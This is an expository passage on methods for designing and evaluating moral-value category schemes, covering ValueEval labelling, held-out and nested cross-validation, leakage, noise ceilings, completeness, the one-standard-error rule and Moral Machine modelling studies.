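In *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments*, Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues (2023) applied the taxonomy to 9,324 arguments, each made up of a conclusion and a premise for or against it. They drew the arguments from six sources, partly to allow tests on unfamiliar kinds of text. The sources include a collection of crowdsourced arguments, an EU platform for citizens' proposals and a book of Islamic sermons and sayings.

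Three crowdworkers read each argument and answered a yes-or-no question about each of the 54 values. For privacy, the question was whether the person making the argument might justify it by adding "because it is good to have privacy". The 4,780 arguments new to this dataset required 774,360 answers. A program that estimates each worker's reliability then combined the three answers to each question into one label. An argument labeled with a value also automatically receives that value's parent categories.

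Some values are very common and others hardly appear:

| Value | Share of arguments | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Be just | 24.0% | 2,240 |
| Be responsible | 13.2% | 1,230 |
| Have pleasure | 3.3% | 310 |
| Be honouring elders | 0.9% | 80 |
| Have loyalty towards friends | 0.4% | 37 |

The category "benevolence: dependability" contains only responsibility and loyalty, and nearly all of its arguments involve responsibility. If each argument had one rating and the noise variance were 1, the standard error of the average rating would be about 0.03 for responsibility and 0.16 for loyalty. In the earlier dataset of 5,270 arguments, "be neat and tidy" applied to only about ten. None of those were in the test set, so Kiesel and colleagues had to exclude the value from their evaluation. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) notes that datasets based on Schwartz have many rare labels,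 which makes the values hard to detect.

### Scores at each level

Kiesel and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, on US arguments about 60 conclusions and tested it on arguments about seven others. Their baseline gives every label to every argument. The F1 score combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of true labels that the model predicts, and a perfect score is 1.

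| Level | Labels | BERT's F1 | Baseline's F1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 54 | 0.25 | 0.16 | +0.09 |
| Categories | 20 | 0.34 | 0.28 | +0.06 |
| Broad groups | 4 | 0.71 | 0.75 | −0.04 |
| Personal or social focus | 2 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Growth or self-protection | 2 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 |

BERT's score rises steeply as the labels get coarser, but so does the score of the baseline, which always answers yes. The baseline does well because the average broad group applies to 60 percent of the test arguments, and most arguments have both labels at each of the two top levels. BERT clearly beat the baseline only on the 54 values. Its lead on the 20 categories could have been due to chance in this test, although it was statistically significant when Kiesel and colleagues added arguments from Africa, China and India. A current language model would probably do better than BERT at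 every level.

An author can't choose the number of categories from these scores, because each row of the table has a different target. For a model, identifying four broad groups is easier than identifying 54 values. A test of granularity would use every scheme to predict the same thing, such as people's ratings of an act.

The ValueEval studies predict which values an argument appeals to, not whether people judge an act right. One argument in the dataset opposes torturing rapists, on the grounds that many accusations are false and innocent people would suffer. Its labels are "have a safe country", "have a stable society" and "be just", but someone who supported the torture could appeal to the same three values.

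An author could test schemes on judgments about right and wrong, such as the 626,714 in *SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021). These judgments cover 32,766 stories from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did, or are thinking of doing, and ask whether they are in the wrong. The stories have no value labels, but if crowdworkers labelled them with the 54 values, an author could see whether 54, 20 or four categories best predict the verdicts on held-out stories.

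### When people label cases inconsistently

The K/n formula assumes that every case is in the right category, which becomes harder to ensure as categories get finer. Kiesel and colleagues report an average agreement between annotators of 0.49 for the 54 values, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They attribute most of the disagreement to the difficulty of handling 54 values at once, and found that annotators sometimes confused values despite the descriptions.

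Kiesel and colleagues give no agreement figures for the coarser levels. Merging values should raise agreement where annotators confuse two values with the same parent, because both values then get the same label. But coarse categories can be unreliable too. Kiesel and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to label arguments with only five moral foundations, such as care and fairness, in which agreement was low because the foundations were vague.

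Mislabelling makes categories look more alike than they are. Suppose people's average rating is −2 for revealing medical secrets and −1 for revealing other secrets, and the two are equally common. The labellers put 20 percent of each kind in the wrong category. The cases labelled "medical" then average

$$0.8 \times (-2) + 0.2 \times (-1) = -1.8$$

and the others average −1.2. The apparent difference is 0.6 instead of 1. In general, if the true difference is $\delta$ and the mislabelling rate is $r$, the apparent difference is $(1-2r)\delta$.

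More cases with the same error rate won't bring the difference back to 1. They also won't remove all the bias, because each labelled category remains a mixture. With one category for all secrets, the squared bias is $\delta^2/4$, or 0.25 here. With 20 percent mislabelled, a split only reduces it to $r(1-r)\delta^2$, which is 0.16. So the split achieves just 36 percent of the possible improvement, or $(1-2r)^2$ in general. The number of cases each half needs before splitting lowers the error therefore rises to about

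$$m > \frac{2\sigma^2}{(1-2r)^2\,\delta^2}$$

The last column of this table uses the earlier example with $\sigma = 1$ and $\delta = 0.2$:

| Mislabelling rate | Apparent difference if the true one is 1 | Share of the improvement kept | Cases needed in each half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 100% | 50 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 64% | 78 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 36% | 139 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 16% | 313 |

An author can estimate the mislabeling rate by having two people label the same cases. If each mislabels 20 percent and their errors are independent, they will agree on 68 percent of cases. Dividing the apparent difference between the weights by 0.6 then recovers the true difference, though some new cases will still end up in the wrong category.

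Having more people label each case also helps. If three people each make independent errors on 20 percent of cases, their majority label is wrong on about 10 percent. Adding new cases does not reduce this labelling error, though it does reduce the error that extra raters of the act would reduce.

Real labellers' errors probably aren't independent. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) trained models to predict which ValueEval arguments annotators would label differently, using eight common categories and the four annotators who had labelled the most arguments in common. The best model had an average F1 of 0.80, against 0.51 for random guessing. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the arguments themselves, and a majority vote may not correct it. On an argument that a multi-party system would bring fresh ideas, one annotator saw universalism while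 another saw achievement and personal security. Both readings are reasonable. A scheme's author who finds many such cases should probably rewrite the definitions or merge the categories before hiring more labellers.

### How psychologists revised their own schemes

Schwartz's theory had ten values in 1992 and 19 in the 2012 revision. The revision split six of the original values, for example dividing security into personal and societal. It kept the other four and added humility and "face" (one's public image), so the two versions are nearly nested.

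To support the revision, Schwartz and colleagues gave a new questionnaire to about 6,000 people in ten countries. They used confirmatory factor analysis, which measures how well a proposed grouping reproduces the correlations between answers, and found that they could tell the 19 values apart. This is evidence that the grouping fits the data used to estimate it. They also reported that the finer values explained people's other beliefs more precisely, which is closer to a test of prediction. But within a sample, 19 values will always explain beliefs at least as well as ten totals made from them. To show that the extra values help, researchers would need to fit both versions to some people and predict the beliefs of others.

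Moral foundations theory has changed less. Its best-known version has five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In 2023, Atari, Haidt and colleagues divided fairness into equality and proportionality (rewarding people according to what they contribute). Here too, much of the evidence came from factor analysis of questionnaire answers, this time from a wider range of countries. The new questionnaire also predicted other measures better than the old one. That evidence is more useful, but the researchers had also rewritten the questions, so the improvement may not be due to the split. A nested comparison would keep the new questions and score fairness once as a single category and once as two.

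Good fit in study after study can also be misleading. Bonifay, Cai and colleagues discuss the p-factor, a proposed general tendency towards mental disorder, whose statistical model is flexible enough to fit very different patterns of data, including implausible ones. Researchers have taken the model's repeated good fit as successful replication, even though its loadings varied markedly between studies. A more convincing test of a value scheme would be to fit its weights in one country and use those same weights to predict answers in another.

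Even that wouldn't settle which scheme a specification should use. Both questionnaires mainly ask people what they care about or whether they agree with general statements. An author who wants to predict verdicts on particular cases can use the schemes with ten, 19, five or six categories as candidates, but would still have to test them on such verdicts.

### A record for each category

Whichever way authors build the series, they should write down what each category means and where it came from. For the clinic, two entries might look like this:

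| | Medical secrets | Loyalty to carers |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Revealing health information that a patient shared in confidence | Going against the wishes of someone who has worked in health care |
| Parent category | Breach of confidence | None |
| Boundary cases | Counts if the wife already suspects; doesn't count if the patient has made the information public | Counts for a retired nurse; undecided for someone who looks after a relative at home |
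| Design cases | 2, 5 and 8 | 10 |

The definition and boundary cases help labellers agree, and the authors can add a boundary case whenever two labellers disagree. If the authors change a ruling, they need to relabel the earlier cases it affects. The last row lists cases that they can't reuse as held-out cases. It also shows that only one case prompted "loyalty to carers", which is a weakness of that category.

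## Dividing the cases, scoring the schemes and choosing one

The authors should set the test cases aside before they draft any categories, because a record of design cases only helps if there are still cases that none of them has read.

### The order of the steps

Suppose the clinic's authors have 4,000 cases. For each one, a single randomly chosen person has said whether to reveal the secret or keep it. The authors could work in this order:

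1. A colleague who won't help draft the schemes draws 1,000 cases at random and keeps them as test cases.
2. The authors read 200 of the other cases and draft nested schemes from them, with 1, 3, 10 and 30 categories.
3. They estimate each scheme's weights on 1,800 fitting cases.
4. They score all four schemes on the remaining 1,000 cases, which are the selection cases, and choose one.
5. They re-estimate the chosen scheme's weights on the fitting and selection cases together, then score it once on the test cases.

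*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes the same division in machine learning, where the three batches are the training, validation and test sets. If the test score is disappointing, the researchers should still report it. They can then revise the scheme, but they will need new test cases to find out whether the revision helped.

Authors with only a few hundred cases don't have enough for separate batches. They can instead use cross-validation, dividing the cases into, say, five parts, fitting a scheme on four of them, scoring it on the fifth, and repeating until each part has been used for scoring. But if they do this for four schemes and keep the best, its score will still overstate how well it performs.

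*Nested cross-validation* deals with this by repeating the choice of scheme inside each round. The researchers hold out one part and run a complete cross-validation on the other four to choose a scheme. They refit that scheme on all four parts before scoring it on the part they held out. With four schemes and five parts at both levels, this takes 105 fits, which require very little computation for a weighted sum.

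The average of the five outer scores estimates how well the whole procedure of choosing and fitting predicts. It isn't the score of any one scheme, since the winning scheme may differ between rounds. If 10 categories win in three rounds and 30 win in two, there are probably too few cases to tell which is better. The method also covers only steps that a computer can repeat. People who designed the categories with the retired nurse in mind can't forget her case, so design cases have to stay out of the method entirely.

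The uncertainty of a cross-validated score is hard to estimate because any two rounds share most of their fitting cases. *Cross-validation* (2021) cites a proof that a single run cannot give an unbiased estimate of the score's standard error.

### Leakage

*Leakage* occurs when information about held-out judgments reaches the scheme, its weights or the choice between schemes. Reading the test cases is the obvious cause, but there are others. People can edit a Reddit story after reading the comments, so the edited text may contain hints of the verdict. Lourie and colleagues therefore took the original text from a copy that a bot posts under each story, and dropped stories without a copy. Labelling can also cause leakage. If the clinic's labellers know that people condemned an act, they may be readier to file it under deception, so they shouldn't see the verdicts.

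Near-copies are a more common problem. Suppose 1,000 cases are 200 dilemmas in five versions each, and the authors hold out a fifth of the cases at random. The chance that a held-out case has at least one other version of the same dilemma among the remaining cases is $1 - 0.2^4$, or about 99.8 percent. A category that captured only the odd wording of one dilemma would then predict the held-out version well. If all five versions stay on the same side of the split, that category gains nothing. This leakage favours schemes with many categories, which can devote some to single dilemmas, so it can lead authors to choose too large a K as well as inflate the final score.

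Lourie and colleagues kept related items together across two datasets. They published the stories and 10,000 pairs of actions taken from them, with crowdworkers' judgments of which action in each pair is less ethical. They divided the pairs the same way as the stories, so training a model on the training pairs doesn't expose it to actions from the test stories.

### Matching the split to the claim

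Holding out cases shows how well a scheme predicts new cases judged by the same people. To claim that it also predicts new people's judgments, authors need to hold out everything that some people said. To claim both at once, they have to hold out people and cases together, which leaves many ratings unused. If 200 people all rate the same 1,000 cases and the authors hold out a fifth of each, they fit on 64 percent of the ratings and test on 4 percent. The other 32 percent share a person or a case with the test ratings, so the authors can't use them. To claim that the scheme predicts judgments about new kinds of situation, they need to hold out whole domains.

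The timing of people's answers can matter too. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, in three to five sessions spread over up to two weeks. When they fitted a model to one of a person's sessions and used it to predict the later ones, the error for the least consistent people usually rose with the number of questions in between. A random split of all of a person's answers would hide this, because both parts would contain early and late answers.

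### What repeated looks do to a held-out set

Authors who dislike a selection score may adjust a category and try again. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes how this goes wrong in machine learning competitions, where teams submit model after model and see each one's score on the same hidden data. Once a team changes its model in response to a score, the model depends on the hidden data, and its score can keep improving while its performance on new data doesn't.

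Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated the effect on pure noise. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, and split them into a training half and a held-out half. They kept an attribute only if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves and passed a low threshold in each. They then used a vote of up to 500 of these attributes to predict the label. No method can beat 50 percent accuracy on new examples with random labels, but the vote scored over 63 percent on the held-out half.

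Each attribute contributes very little to that result. About 500 of the 10,000 will pass the check by luck, with an average correlation of about 0.015 in the held-out half. But adding up 500 of these moves the vote's average by about a third of a standard deviation, which is enough to get 63 percent right. Every attribute in the vote had passed a held-out check, much as a category might if an author kept it because it "also worked" on the selection cases. Dwork and colleagues point out that cross-validation would not have helped, since the same data would still be used both to choose the attributes and to score the vote.

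Their remedy is a program called Thresholdout, which controls the analyst's access to the held-out data. When the analyst asks for a score, the program compares the training and held-out scores. If they are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the held-out data. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. In the experiment on pure noise, Thresholdout prevented the false 63 percent. When 20 of the attributes were related to the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

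The number of questions that expose overfitting can grow only with the square of the size of the held-out set, a limit that *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also notes. For a value scheme, the constants are a bigger obstacle. If an author wants 20 answers, each within 5 points of the truth, with 95 percent confidence and a budget of one, the theorem's guarantee requires about 4.5 million held-out cases. Fewer may be enough in practice, and Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiment than the proof requires. But if the 20 schemes are fixed in advance, a standard bound gives the same accuracy with about 1,340 cases. An author comparing four nested schemes can easily fix them in advance and probably should, though Hardt thinks that fixing every analysis in advance is too restrictive for most data science.

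Even if the schemes are fixed in advance, the winner's score on the selection cases tends to be too high, because the winner is chosen partly by luck. If ten schemes are equally good, and the difference between any two has a standard error of 0.9 points on those cases, the winner's score will be about 1 point too high on average. *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation* (2024) warns that the problem is worse on small datasets.

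### Correcting for a search without holding cases out

Formulas can also estimate held-out error from fitting error. A common one adds $2\sigma^2K/n$ to the average squared fitting error. Harris (2016) explains in *Prediction Error After Model Search* that such formulas assume the model was fixed in advance. In the earlier search through 20 useless features, the formula adds 0.02 for the extra weight, but the search creates a gap of about 0.09 between fitting and held-out error.

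Harris's alternative is to make two noisy copies of the ratings. If $y$ is a rating and $\omega$ is random noise with variance $\alpha\sigma^2$, the copies are

$$y^* = y + \omega, \qquad y^- = y - \frac{\omega}{\alpha}$$

Their covariance is $\sigma^2 - \alpha\sigma^2/\alpha = 0$, so the two copies are independent if the noise is normally distributed. The method runs the search on $y^*$ and checks the result against $y^-$, correcting for the extra noise. A small $\alpha$ keeps the search close to the original one but makes the second copy very noisy. With $\alpha = 0.25$, that copy has five times the original noise variance. Averaging over many random draws of $\omega$ helps offset this.

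This uses every case for fitting, which helps when cases are scarce. But Harris mainly estimates the error on new ratings of the same cases, whereas a specification has to handle new ones. The method also assumes that the noise variance is known and equal everywhere. It works only if a computer can repeat the whole search, so authors who draft categories by reading will still need held-out cases.

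### Accuracy, log loss and calibration

*Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that a scheme predicts correctly. It is easy to understand but depends heavily on how common each verdict is. In Lourie and colleagues' development data, 54.4 percent of the judgments blame someone other than the story's author, so a program that always gave that answer would be right more than half the time. Accuracy also does not measure how confident the scheme was in each prediction.

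*Log loss* takes confidence into account. If a scheme gives probability $p$ to the verdict that a person actually gave, it scores $-\ln p$, and lower is better. Suppose 60 percent of people would reveal the secret in some case. These are the average scores of four predictions:

| Predicted share for "reveal" | Matches the majority? | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Yes | 0.673 |
| 0.55 | Yes | 0.678 |
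| 0.45 | No | 0.718 |
| 0.95 | Yes | 1.229 |

The prediction of 0.95 does as well on accuracy as 0.60 and better than 0.45, but it has by far the worst log loss of the four. Lourie and colleagues recommend scoring predictions against the full division of opinion in this way. However, a few confident mistakes can dominate the average, because a prediction of 0.001 for the verdict a person gives has a loss of 6.9. If one scheme wins on log loss, it is worth checking whether the win comes from a handful of cases.

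*Calibration* is how closely the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, in the cases where a well-calibrated scheme predicts 70 percent "reveal", about 70 percent of people say "reveal". A perfectly calibrated scheme can still be useless. If 55 percent of all verdicts are "reveal", predicting 55 percent for every case is well calibrated but doesn't distinguish one case from another.

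Poor calibration can also distort a comparison between schemes. A fine scheme fitted to few cases tends to have weights that are too large, which makes its predictions overconfident and its log loss high even when it ranks cases well. Lourie and colleagues recommend correcting this before comparing models by using *temperature scaling*, which divides the scores behind the probabilities by a single number. This changes how confident the predictions are but not which verdict is most probable. Authors should estimate that number on cases they won't use to compare the schemes.

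### The noise ceiling

The *noise ceiling* is the best score any predictor could reach, given that people disagree with each other and with themselves. If 65 percent of people would reveal the secret in a case, the best guess about a random person is "reveal", which will be right 65 percent of the time. If half of the clinic's cases divide people 65 to 35 and the other half 95 to 5, the ceiling on accuracy is 80 percent.

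To estimate the ceiling, authors need several people's judgments on the same cases. A random sample of perhaps 100 cases, each judged by 20 people, is enough for a rough figure. For numerical ratings, authors can estimate the noise variance $\sigma^2$, which is the lowest squared error any scheme can reach, by taking half the average squared difference between two people's ratings of the same case.

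For verdicts, averaging the majority's share over all the cases overestimates the accuracy ceiling when there are few raters. Suppose a case truly divides people 50 to 50 and three people judge it. They will be unanimous a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise, so the majority's share will average 75 percent, although the ceiling is 50 percent. Lourie and colleagues correct for this by using all the cases together to estimate how divisive cases tend to be, adjusting each case's shares accordingly, and calculating the expected score of a predictor that knew the true shares. In simulations modelled on their Reddit stories, the estimated ceiling was off by 0.1 percent, or by 1.1 percent with only three judgments per case.

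A scheme fitted to one person has a different ceiling, which depends on how often that person gives the same answer twice. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and repeated six of the comparisons throughout. In the larger of their two studies, with 52 people, participants made their usual choice about 99 percent of the time when nearly everyone agreed on the answer, but 86 to 88 percent of the time on three controversial comparisons. Only five people never changed their answer to any of the six. People took longer when they departed from their usual choice, which suggests that carelessness wasn't the main cause of the changes.

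Keswani and colleagues repeated the design with 404 people, who changed their answers about 6 to 20 percent of the time, more often on harder comparisons. Inconsistency also made people harder to predict. When each person had a separate model, the held-out error was as much as 16 points higher for the least consistent group than for the most consistent. An author who saw only those errors might try to reduce them with finer categories, and much of that effort would be wasted.

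Two mistakes are easy to make when turning such figures into a ceiling. The first is to take the rate at which people make their "usual choice" at face value. The usual choice is whichever answer a person gave more often, so even someone who flipped a coin ten times would appear 62 percent consistent on average. The second is to use the rate at which two answers match, which sets the ceiling too low. Someone who makes their usual choice 87 percent of the time will give matching answers on two occasions only $0.87^2 + 0.13^2$, or 77 percent, of the time, but a predictor that always names the usual choice will be right 87 percent of the time.

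Some changed answers may also not be noise. Keswani and colleagues found that the most consistent people came to rely on fewer features over the sessions. They may have been tired, or they may have been working out what they really thought. If they were working out what they thought, a ceiling that treats the change as noise hides something an author would want to know.

### Completeness

An accuracy of 70 percent is poor if the ceiling is 95 and excellent if it is 71. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, propose a ratio that takes this into account, which they published in its final form in 2022:

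$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{error of baseline} - \text{error of model}}{\text{error of baseline} - \text{lowest possible error}}$$

The baseline is a naive rule, such as always predicting the most common verdict. If that rule is wrong in 45 percent of the clinic's cases, a scheme in 30 percent and the best possible predictor in 20 percent, the scheme removes 15 of the 25 percentage points of avoidable error, so it is 60 percent complete. Fudenberg and colleagues found that a leading theory of how people value gambles was 95 percent complete, despite a large average error. The best model they tried for how people imitate random sequences was only 24 percent complete.

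They estimate the lowest possible error with a lookup table that stores the best single prediction for each distinct combination of features in the data, and they score the table by cross-validation. This needs many judgments for each combination. With sparser data, researchers often substitute the error of a flexible machine learning program, though Liang notes that this error may not be the true minimum.

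How complete a scheme appears depends on which features are given to the lookup table it is compared with. The single category "harm" could not tell the clinic's cases A and B apart. A lookup table with only the harm score couldn't either, so the scheme would be rated 100 percent complete even though its predictions would be far from both ratings. Authors should therefore measure every scheme against the same ceiling, estimated from repeated judgments on the cases themselves.

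*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) adds a version of completeness that averages over the predictions a theory allows instead of using the best-fitting one. This version penalizes a scheme that could have fitted almost anything. It is useful for judging a theory of values, but an author who will fit the weights anyway will care more about the original ratio.

### Comparing two schemes on the same cases

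Suppose the clinic's 10-category scheme gets 700 of the 1,000 selection cases right and the 30-category scheme gets 714. Each score has a standard error of more than 1.4 percentage points, which is the difference between them. But these standard errors overstate the uncertainty in the difference, because both schemes were tested on the same cases and were right or wrong together on most of them. They differ on only 80 cases, of which the 30-category scheme gets 47 right and the 10-category scheme gets 33.

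Count each win for the finer scheme as +1, each loss as −1 and every other case as 0. The average is 14/1,000, a gain of 1.4 points. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.080 - 0.014^2}{1000}} \approx 0.0089$$

or about 0.9 points. The gain is therefore about 1.6 standard errors. If the schemes were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 47 to 33 would still turn up about 15 percent of the time, so this result isn't decisive.

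The calculation is valid only if the 1,000 cases are independent. If they are 200 dilemmas in five versions each, and a scheme that wins on one version of a dilemma wins on all five, the standard error is about 2 points and the gain is very weak evidence that the scheme is better.

If the true gain is 1.4 points, it would equal two standard errors at about 1,630 cases. The authors can run both schemes on new cases and ask people only about the ones where the predictions differ, because with two possible verdicts, schemes that make the same prediction are both right or both wrong. If the predictions differ as often as they did here, that would take about 130 new verdicts rather than 1,630.

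### The one-standard-error rule

When the evidence is this weak, a common way to choose is the *one-standard-error rule*, which picks the coarsest scheme whose score is within one standard error of the best. *Exhuming nonnegative garrote from oblivion using suitable initial estimates* (2022) traces the rule to 1984 work on decision trees, where it produced simpler and more stable trees with nearly the same error.

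The coarser scheme scores 1.4 points below the finer one. The authors use the standard error of the difference, which makes the largest gap the rule allows 0.9 points, so they keep the finer scheme. But the usual version of the rule, which *Correlated Random Coefficient Distributions in Linear Panel Models* (2026) states formally, uses the standard error of the best scheme's own score. That is 1.43 points here, so the coarser scheme would just qualify and be chosen instead.

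The version based on the difference seems better because it accounts for both schemes having faced the same cases. *Resonance Statistics -Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation* (2026) compares the two approaches on a nuclear physics problem with a known answer. The usual rule gave far too few resonances (the peaks the researchers were counting), while a version that allowed for the shared data came very close to the true number.

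A stricter threshold also reverses the choice. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) observes that no principled threshold exists, only conventions. These include one standard error and about 1.6 standard errors, which corresponds to a one-sided 5 percent test. The finer scheme leads by 1.57 standard errors, so it passes the looser threshold but narrowly fails the stricter one. Authors should choose a threshold before they see the scores, because otherwise they can pick one that selects the scheme they already preferred.

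### When to prefer the coarser scheme

If two schemes predict about equally well, there are good reasons to choose the coarser one. A short list of categories takes less work to label, and people can read it and argue about it. Also, if the researchers tried many fine schemes and only a few coarse ones, the best fine scheme is more likely to owe its score to luck.

This does not mean that the coarser scheme is closer to what people value. The rule works worst when there are few selection cases. With 100 instead of 1,000, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.8 points, and the rule would discard a real improvement of 2 points most of the time. *Lasso tuning through the flexible-weighted bootstrap* (2019) reports a simulation in which the rule picked models half the size of those with the lowest error, about what one would get by fitting on 23 percent of the data.

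Sometimes there is no reason to prefer simplicity. *Identifying and Fitting Eclipse Maps of Exoplanets with Cross-Validation* (2024) uses the simpler of two models when their scores are within a standard error of each other. It does not apply this rule when tuning how strongly to smooth a map, because there is no prior reason to favour more smoothing. Authors tuning the amount of shrinkage are in much the same position and can choose the amount that scores best. The rule is also a poor reason to remove a category for a rare and serious harm, such as the one for patients at risk of suicide.

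### Reading fitting and held-out error together

Fitting error and held-out error often show what is wrong with a scheme. The percentages in this table are invented for a case where the lowest possible error is 20 percent.

| Fitting error | Held-out error | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (34%) | High (35%) | Underfitting: the categories are too broad, an important one is missing, or labellers often misfile cases | Split or add categories, or rewrite the definitions. More cases of the same kind will help little |
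| Low (12%) | High (33%) | Overfitting, or held-out cases that differ in kind from the fitting cases | Merge categories, shrink the weights or collect more fitting cases. Check how the authors made the split |
| Near the limit (19%) | Near the limit (21%) | The scheme captures nearly everything that is predictable | Look for a coarser scheme that does as well. As Liang advises, measure something new, such as who is judging, if predictions must improve |
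| Below the limit (14%) | Below the limit (15%) | Leakage, or a mistake in estimating the ceiling | Look for near-copies across the split, then estimate the ceiling again |

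## What the Moral Machine studies found

The Moral Machine was the largest public collection of moral judgments when it appeared. Researchers can use it to compare category schemes on far more held-out judgments than most could collect themselves. The two main modelling studies date from 2018 to 2020 and cover human judgments rather than the behaviour of AI systems.

### The game and its twenty characters

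Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, collected 39.6 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. In each dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes have failed and the visitor decides which of two groups it should spare. A group has one to five characters, drawn from a set of twenty:

- man, woman, elderly man, elderly woman, boy, girl, baby in a stroller, pregnant woman
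- male and female doctors, executives and athletes
- large man, large woman, homeless person, criminal
- dog, cat

A session has 13 dilemmas. Twelve test six contrasts, two dilemmas for each: humans against pets, young against old, male against female, fit against less fit, high against low status, and more lives against fewer. The thirteenth is random. The program also varies whether the car must swerve, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Awad and colleagues found the strongest preferences for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

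### Eighteen features and a separate set of weights for each person

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* uses an 18 by 24 grid to convert 24 items (the twenty characters and four circumstances) into 18 more abstract features. Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020) list these features in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*. Fourteen, such as "old", "doctor" and "non-human", describe characters. The other four are intervening, being a passenger, crossing legally and crossing illegally.

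The grid makes the scheme coarser. A female doctor counts as female, human and a doctor, so being a doctor adds the same amount to a woman's value as to a man's. A dog and a cat both count only as non-human, so they have equal value.

If $U$ is the value of the outcome when the car swerves minus the value when it stays on course, the model predicts that a respondent will choose to swerve with probability

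$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U}}$$

A difference of 0 gives 50 percent, and a difference of 1 gives 73 percent.

Each respondent has their own 18 weights, which the model treats as draws from a normal distribution around a group average. It estimates the average and the spread along with the individual weights. This is shrinkage again, but it pulls a person's weights towards the group average instead of pulling a fine category towards a broad one.

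The researchers fitted the model to each respondent's first eight judgments and predicted the other five. They did this with 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 respondents, and compared the model with three simpler ones:

| Model | What has a weight | Whose weights |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | 24 characters and circumstances | One set for everyone |
| Benchmark 2 | 18 features | One set for everyone |
| Benchmark 3 | 18 features | A set for each person, fitted alone |
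| Full model | 18 features | A set for each person, pulled towards the group |

The gap between benchmarks 1 and 2 measures the gain from abstraction. The gap between benchmark 2 and the full model measures the gain from letting people differ, and the gap between benchmark 3 and the full model measures the gain from shrinkage. These last two gaps also include any effect of learning which weights go together, because only the full model does this. It might learn, for example, that people who value infants highly also tend to value pregnant women highly.

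The accuracy of the full model and of benchmarks 1 and 2 rose steadily as the number of respondents grew. Benchmark 3 didn't improve, because it estimates each person's weights from that person's answers alone. Each person made only eight yes-or-no choices, and the model has 18 weights, so estimating individual weights from such short sessions requires some form of shrinkage.

Abstraction should matter most in the smallest samples. Four respondents provide 32 fitting judgments, barely more than one for each of the 24 weights in benchmark 1. With 128 respondents there are 1,024 fitting judgments, so merging 24 weights into 18 reduces variance only slightly. The test sets are also small. A single run with 128 respondents has 640 test judgments, so an accuracy of around 75 percent would have a standard error of about 1.7 points.

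The researchers also checked the model against response times, which they hadn't used to fit it. In 22,451 judgments by 1,727 Americans, people took longer to decide dilemmas where the model's prediction was close to 50 percent. The weights therefore seem to capture which choices people find hard.

### Later tests of the individual model

Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, applied the same method to a German study in which people drove a virtual car and chose which obstacle to hit. The model correctly predicted 82 percent of held-out choices. Accuracy improved when Sivill weakened the assumption that people's weights lie close to the group average, so the original settings had probably pulled individuals' weights too far toward that average. Accuracy reached 85.5 percent when Sivill also used each driver's answers to general questions,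 such as whether protecting oneself should come before protecting others, but this result varied a lot between splits of the data.

That study used six features for six characters, so it did not test abstraction. Sivill then tried the model on a more varied set of twenty dilemmas, ranging from coma patients to bear attacks, and changed the number of features. Held-out accuracy increased with the number of features up to seven, then fell. With eleven features, the fitting procedure failed to converge.

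This rise and fall is what underfitting and overfitting would predict, but it doesn't show that people have seven moral considerations. Sivill explicitly declines to conclude that seven features are enough, and attributes the fall to the model's poor handling of features that apply to few dilemmas. Twenty dilemmas give little information about eleven features, however many people answer them. With 200 dilemmas, the best number of features might well be higher.

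Wiedeman and colleagues compared the individual model with a neural network on simulated respondents and found that the network predicted better when the respondents' weights were far from normally distributed. Because the simulated respondents made choices using the same 18 features, the comparison is useful for choosing a fitting method but can't show whether 18 is the right number of features for real people.

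### From one weight to 211

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, predicted the choices of people in general instead of fitting each person separately. They used the 15.2 million judgments in which both groups are pedestrians. For each of five splits, they fitted their models on about 80 percent of the data and tested them on the rest, keeping all judgments on the same dilemma together.

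The researchers began with three schemes. The "utilitarian" one gives each of the twenty characters a weight and adds up the weights on each side. The "deontological" one has one weight for whether the car must swerve to save a side and another for whether that side is crossing illegally, and it ignores who the characters are. The "hybrid" scheme combines the two. For comparison, they trained a neural network on the same information.

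| Model | Weights | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | 2 | 0.630 |
| Utilitarian | 20 | 0.719 |
| Hybrid | 22 | 0.756 |
| Hybrid with six added contrasts | 28 | 0.760 |
| Final scheme, with three-way combinations | 211 | 0.768 |
| Neural network | About 3,500 | 0.768 |
| Table lookup (upper bound) | | 0.804 |

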